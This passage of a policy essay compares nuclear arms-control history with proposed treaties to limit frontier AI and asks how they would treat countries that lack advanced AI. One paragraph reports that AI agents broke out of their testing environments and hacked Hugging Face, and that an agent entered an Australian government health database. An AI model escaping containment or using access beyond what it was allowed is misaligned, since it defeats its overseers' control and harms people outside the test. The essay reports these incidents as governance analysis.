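Battleships were the only weapons or materials in these agreements that governments expected to decide a war. The Washington treaty held for almost 15 years, partly because navies could count each other's ships and partly because all three main powers wanted to save money. It ended once Japan's leaders thought they might have to fight the United States. Countries might accept a ratio more easily for nuclear weapons, since a country can deter an attack with fewer warheads than its enemy has. China kept a very small arsenal for decades, but it would probably not sign a treaty that made its lower number permanent.

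The chemical weapons ban succeeded because the great powers had little use for gas. Their soldiers had masks and protective suits, and the largest holders also had nuclear weapons to deter a gas attack. The United States might be able to rely on its conventional forces in a world without nuclear weapons, but Pakistan and North Korea face enemies with much stronger conventional forces and have no comparable substitute for the bomb. Cheating on a nuclear ban would also matter more, because ten hidden bombs might decide a war between great powers, while a few hidden tonnes of sarin would hardly change it.

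Staggered deadlines like those of the Montreal Protocol are safe only when a country that complies late does not threaten the others. Using CFCs for ten more years gave a country cheaper refrigerators. If a country kept its bombs for ten years after its rivals had disarmed, it could dictate terms to them. The 1946 negotiations over international control of the atomic bomb faced this problem. The NPT also staggers its deadlines, but it gives the extra time to the stronger states.

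The protocol's funding and voting rules are easier to copy. Its donors together pay about $330 million a year into its fund, while the Congressional Budget Office expects the United States alone to spend about $95 billion a year on its nuclear forces over the coming decade. Nuclear-armed states could easily afford to pay countries that never threatened to build a bomb. They could also accept a double majority for decisions about spending on nuclear medicine or a larger fuel bank, though they would not let one decide the size of their arsenals.

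Trading access for benefits, which some plans for sharing the gains from AI also propose, works only if the weaker side has something the stronger side needs. Indonesia had a virus that scientists could not yet get elsewhere. Kazakhstan mines about two fifths of the world's uranium, but the United States and Russia already have far more fissile material than their weapons need. If Kazakhstan stopped selling, the shortage would affect power stations but not either country's arsenal.

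## Proposals to control advanced AI, seen from states without it

Some countries without frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, control parts of the supply chain that its builders badly need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 per cent of the market for such chips, and two or three companies, two of them South Korean, dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes these bottlenecks because its draft treaty depends on them.

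Most countries have no such hold over the technology. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models that anyone can download come from China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Chips are just as concentrated. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in their sample and China about 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for all other countries.

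It is harder to say who "has" AI than who has the bomb. People in Kenya or Peru can use an American model over the internet, and companies there can rent chips in a foreign data centre. But they cannot build such a model themselves, and its owner or the owner's government can cut them off.

### Where the likeness to the bomb holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers mostly agree that both technologies have civil and military uses, affect the balance of power and might cause harm on a global scale. They also point to large differences. The table lists the main ones and what each seems to mean for a country without frontier AI.

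| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | For a country without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Governments | Mostly private companies | It has to deal with foreign companies as well as foreign governments |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone who has a model's files can copy them almost for free | It may get an older model for nothing |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | A few governments can cut off its supply |
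| Civil use | Electricity, medicine, some industry | Almost every part of the economy | Going without costs it much more |
| Barrier to entry | The material needed for a bomb changes little | The computing needed for a given ability falls quickly | It can catch up unless someone also restricts research |

Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, and fewer companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. Chip controls would still be hard to enforce because chips give off no radiation and are therefore harder to find than uranium. They would also do less to restrict anyone who has a leaked model, since it is already trained.

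The barrier also falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a model of a given ability drops by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, the number would drop by a factor of 81, and a training run that takes 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips two years would take them about nine days. Denying chips to a country therefore only delays it, unless scientists everywhere also stop looking for better methods. A ban on that research would be far more intrusive than the NPT, which leaves nuclear physicists free to do research.

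Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the comparison fails, since it helps to know which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Most of this work is about how the great powers should treat each other, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider other states. They warn that control by a club of advanced states could divide the world into tiers, as critics say the nuclear regime has done.

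### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental work. They think it could kill everyone. Their draft treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. (GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times that many, by Belfield's figures.) Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site open to inspection.

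The treaty would cover countries that have never trained a large model, because they might overtake the leading countries if those countries stopped development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

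| | NPT | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What the strongest states give up | No bombs; they promise to negotiate, with no date | Larger training runs, at once; they keep their existing models and chips |
| Who changes the rules | A majority of parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states | The United States and China, by agreement |
| Who judges a breach | The IAEA's Board, then the Security Council | The United States and China, by agreement |
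| How a party leaves | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice; it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
| How members treat outsiders | They sell nuclear material only under safeguards | They normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment |

The proposal in the first row is much fairer than the NPT. Its limit on training is the same for everyone and mostly restricts the two countries that wrote it, since hardly anyone else trains models that large. American companies would have to give up their lead. Still, 50 to 100 models were already over the limit by mid-2025, and their owners could keep using them. A country without such a model could download one of the older public ones but could not lawfully train its equal while the treaty lasted. The treaty's start date would work rather like the NPT's cut-off date.

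The rest of the table is less fair than the NPT. The United States and China would be the first and perhaps the only members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, so either could block a surprise inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. Each would use its own intelligence services to check the other, and the treaty's technical staff would have to give both governments everything they learned. This would be a real check on both, but a country like Brazil would have to rely on China to catch American cheating. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them.

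Scher and colleagues defend the small Council partly by arguing that it can react quickly. This argument is weak, because their draft already lets the head of the technical staff change the limits immediately, for 30 days, in an emergency. A larger council could review such changes afterwards without slowing them down. Their better argument is that neither Washington nor Beijing would join a body that could outvote it. But each could keep a veto over the training limits and still let other countries decide on matters like medical exemptions or shared computing.

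Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but because China would sit on the Council, the draft suggests that Taiwan simply declare itself bound by the rules. It accepts nuclear inspections in a similar way. Countries with "specific leverage over AI development" might later join the Council, which could help South Korea or the Netherlands but not Bolivia or Ghana, which have no such leverage.

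Finally, as a last resort, any party could sabotage or bomb a member's or outsider's project if it had credible evidence that the project was aimed at superintelligence. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but don't mention that inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium afterwards. They also argue that states would have a reason to join because members could own chips without fear of such an attack, though this threat would bring in members without improving their terms.

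The treaty's ordinary terms would be generous to many small countries. The Council's members would pay the regular budget. Members could normally buy AI chips and use existing models, and the technical staff could permit larger training runs for medicine or other safe purposes. If Scher and colleagues are right about extinction, a government with no prospect of building frontier AI would probably be better off under this treaty than with none, though it would have very little say in how the treaty developed.

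### Chips in return for rules

Belfield's 2024 proposal would let AI development continue under supervision. Each country would regulate large training runs at home, and a new International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would check that the country's rules were good enough. Under a second agreement, only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share access and benefits.

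This is a fairer test than a cut-off date, because any country could in principle pass it. But passing would cost some countries much more than others. A country with no large AI company would have to set up a competent regulator just to buy chips for its hospitals and universities. Rich countries could pay for that, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund pays for new equipment. The countries that make the chips could also refuse to sell to a country that had passed, and that country could do little about it.

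Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz summarises, is named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Countries that joined would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and withhold chips and other inputs from countries that did not. The benefits to a country without frontier AI would depend on the promise to share, which resembles Article IV of the NPT. "Broad sharing" means little until someone sets an amount, whereas members can check whether a shipment of chips has arrived. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited number of states, with norms on its use and some sharing of benefits.

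Benefits could be chips, access to models, or money. Chips give a country the most independence, but they also help it train dangerous models, the same drawback as IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle. Using a model over the internet is safer for everyone else and could greatly help a country short of doctors, but the supplier can switch it off, just as Iran's partners in Eurodif withheld its uranium. Scher and colleagues mention cutting off access as a further penalty for countries outside the treaty they propose.

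Sharing money carries the least risk of spreading the technology. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a set share of the world economy. A company can easily agree to this while such profits look unlikely. Holding the company to its promise will be difficult if it earns them, because most of the recipients will be foreigners who can't vote in the country whose courts enforce it.

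In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes instead that private companies build the most advanced AI and that people and governments everywhere be free to buy their shares, under rules set by the government of the country hosting the companies. Shareholders have a legal claim to profits, which is firmer than a promise to share them. But buying shares takes money. Malawi's economy produces roughly $12 billion a year, so even if the country spent all of it, it could buy only about 1.2 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, while Norway's oil fund could buy the whole company. The host government could also tax the profits or take control of the company in an emergency, and foreign shareholders could not outvote it.

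### Deterrence by sabotage, and an agreement that ends

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that great powers would keep to a voluntary halt. They expect rivals to hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others would steal its secrets, hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them.

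A country without frontier AI is not a party to this arrangement and makes none of its decisions. It gains if the threats slow down a reckless project, and it may suffer if they fail. Fighting could also take place on its territory, since American companies have built data centres abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues do propose putting data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on how each side would escalate.

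*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and keep them from "rogue actors", a term it applies to terrorist groups and "small pariah states". Terrorists should not have these chips, but states are harder to classify, because governments disagree about which of them are pariahs, and the exporters would decide. A large state with a similar record would not be classed as rogue and would be a party to deterrence instead. The strategy therefore gives states a reason to become powerful enough to avoid being classed as rogue.

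Finke addresses how the restrictions would end, which most other proposals leave open. Finke assumes that NATO members and China have signed an agreement limiting AI training. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. Any party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

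An end date protects weaker parties from a permanent freeze, a protection that the states without the bomb lost in 1995. But if the two leading powers wanted to race again, they could also use the end date here by refusing to agree on conditions, and every other country would lose the benefit of their restraint. Finke also suggests, as a variation, that the consent of only some of the parties might be enough to move on.

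The reasoning behind the four months shows that the withdrawal clause serves the leading countries. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest data centre of this kind so far took about four months to build, so the parties would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. A poor member might want that right for a different reason, such as the leaders failing to deliver what they had promised.

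### The fairness objection, made about AI

The fairness objection is in one respect stronger for AI than for the bomb. AI may diagnose illness, teach children and raise wages, and a rule that denies a country the means to build it may also deny the country many of these benefits. Christopher Ford could tell critics of the NPT that going without a useless weapon is no great loss, but nobody can say the same about going without AI.

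In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a version of such a rule, which divided the world into three groups for the export of AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. Roughly 120 countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, faced limits on how many they could buy. China, Russia and others under arms embargoes were largely shut out. The government of Poland, a NATO member that the United States would defend with nuclear weapons, objected to the limits. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect. The rule showed how quickly a single exporter can divide states into classes without negotiating with any of them.

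Governments in the global South have mostly asked for access and a voice, and many also want controls. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the global South, where computing power, skilled people, data and money were scarcest. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Since at least 2023, China's government has opposed exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. China is also defending its own access to chips, but poorer countries can use the same argument.

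Good evidence supports the complaint about procedure. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, most of them in the global South, took part in none. Participation may still change little. Marie-Therese Png warns in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022) that organisers can include people from the South without changing the structures that harm them. Many non-aligned diplomats said much the same about the NPT talks.

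### Does restraint by the leaders benefit everyone?

A strong reply in defense of a halt is that every state gains when the leading countries hold back, because people everywhere may suffer if companies lose control of a very powerful AI system. A halt on frontier AI would restrain the countries that have it, whereas in the nuclear case the five recognized nuclear powers kept their weapons and the states without the bomb gained mostly from each other's restraint.

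There is already some evidence that such accidents cross borders. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also reports that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia has no frontier developer and no say over OpenAI's tests. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they suggest that loss of control is not a problem for the United States alone.

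Even if every country faced the same danger, a halt could leave some of them worse off unless they were compensated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a halt lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent and that a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage to each country. The halt is then worth 6 units to each. If a leading country gives up benefits worth 2 and a poorer country gives up benefits worth 7, the leading country is better off by 4 and the poorer one is worse off by 1. A payment of 2 from the leading country to the poorer one would leave both better off than without a halt. It is unclear which countries would give up more. American companies would lose the most money, but a country with few doctors might lose more lives.

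The reply works less well for harms the leaders would not share. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Concentration of power threatens those who do not have it. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that a powerful AI endangers rival states whether or not its owner keeps control of it.

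Safety rules that only make AI obey its owner would therefore remove the danger that all states share, but not the danger to states without advanced AI. They might even increase that danger, since a government can do more with an AI system it can trust. Such rules would also leave jobs at risk. Well over a million people in the Philippines work in call centres and similar services for foreign companies. A perfectly safe model could replace them, and most of the profits and taxes would go to the country that owned it.

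This gives weaker countries a reason to prefer a halt over supervised development, though their demands for access might suggest the opposite. A halt would also stop the leaders from pulling further ahead. Belfield's system and Chips for Peace would let them continue, so those proposals need a much firmer promise to share the gains. Although the reply justifies restraint by the leaders, it does not justify letting them alone decide when that restraint ends.

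### The politics of 2026

Governments spent much of the autumn of 2026 discussing AI but agreed to very little control of it. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 speakers at the UN General Assembly that September mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

On 21 September, leaders and ministers of 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland published. They asked for compulsory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Brazil and India were not on the published list.

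The signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They also said that countries in all regions should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Evaluation would let Kenya judge a foreign model for itself, a useful ability that few governments now have. But the call proposed no fund, no supply of chips and no rule on who would run the institution. It states the aim of fairness clearly but does not say what fairness would require of states, as was true of the UN's 1965 call for an "acceptable balance" in the NPT.

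President Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council on 23 September that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance at the same meeting. China's position is closer to what most weaker countries ask for, though it commits China to little as long as the United States blocks any agreement. The Security Council would also be an awkward body to oversee AI controls, because the two leading AI powers both have a veto there.

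At that meeting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would be fairer than broader controls because it would bind every country equally and deny poorer countries nothing they need. It would not address loss of control over AI or the concentration of power.

Meanwhile, the two leading powers, the United States and China, agreed in Beijing in May to hold new talks about AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In late September they established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange set for November, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements.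 *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (The Star, 2026) reported that in October the two sides were discussing whether to make cooperation on AI a result of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which would benefit every country, but a country like Australia would hear of an incident only if the United States or China chose to pass it on.

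France tried to keep a wider group involved. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026) refers to advanced AI that is "widely available to all" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. A shared framework would help countries that cannot afford to design their own tests, provided companies let outsiders use it on their models.
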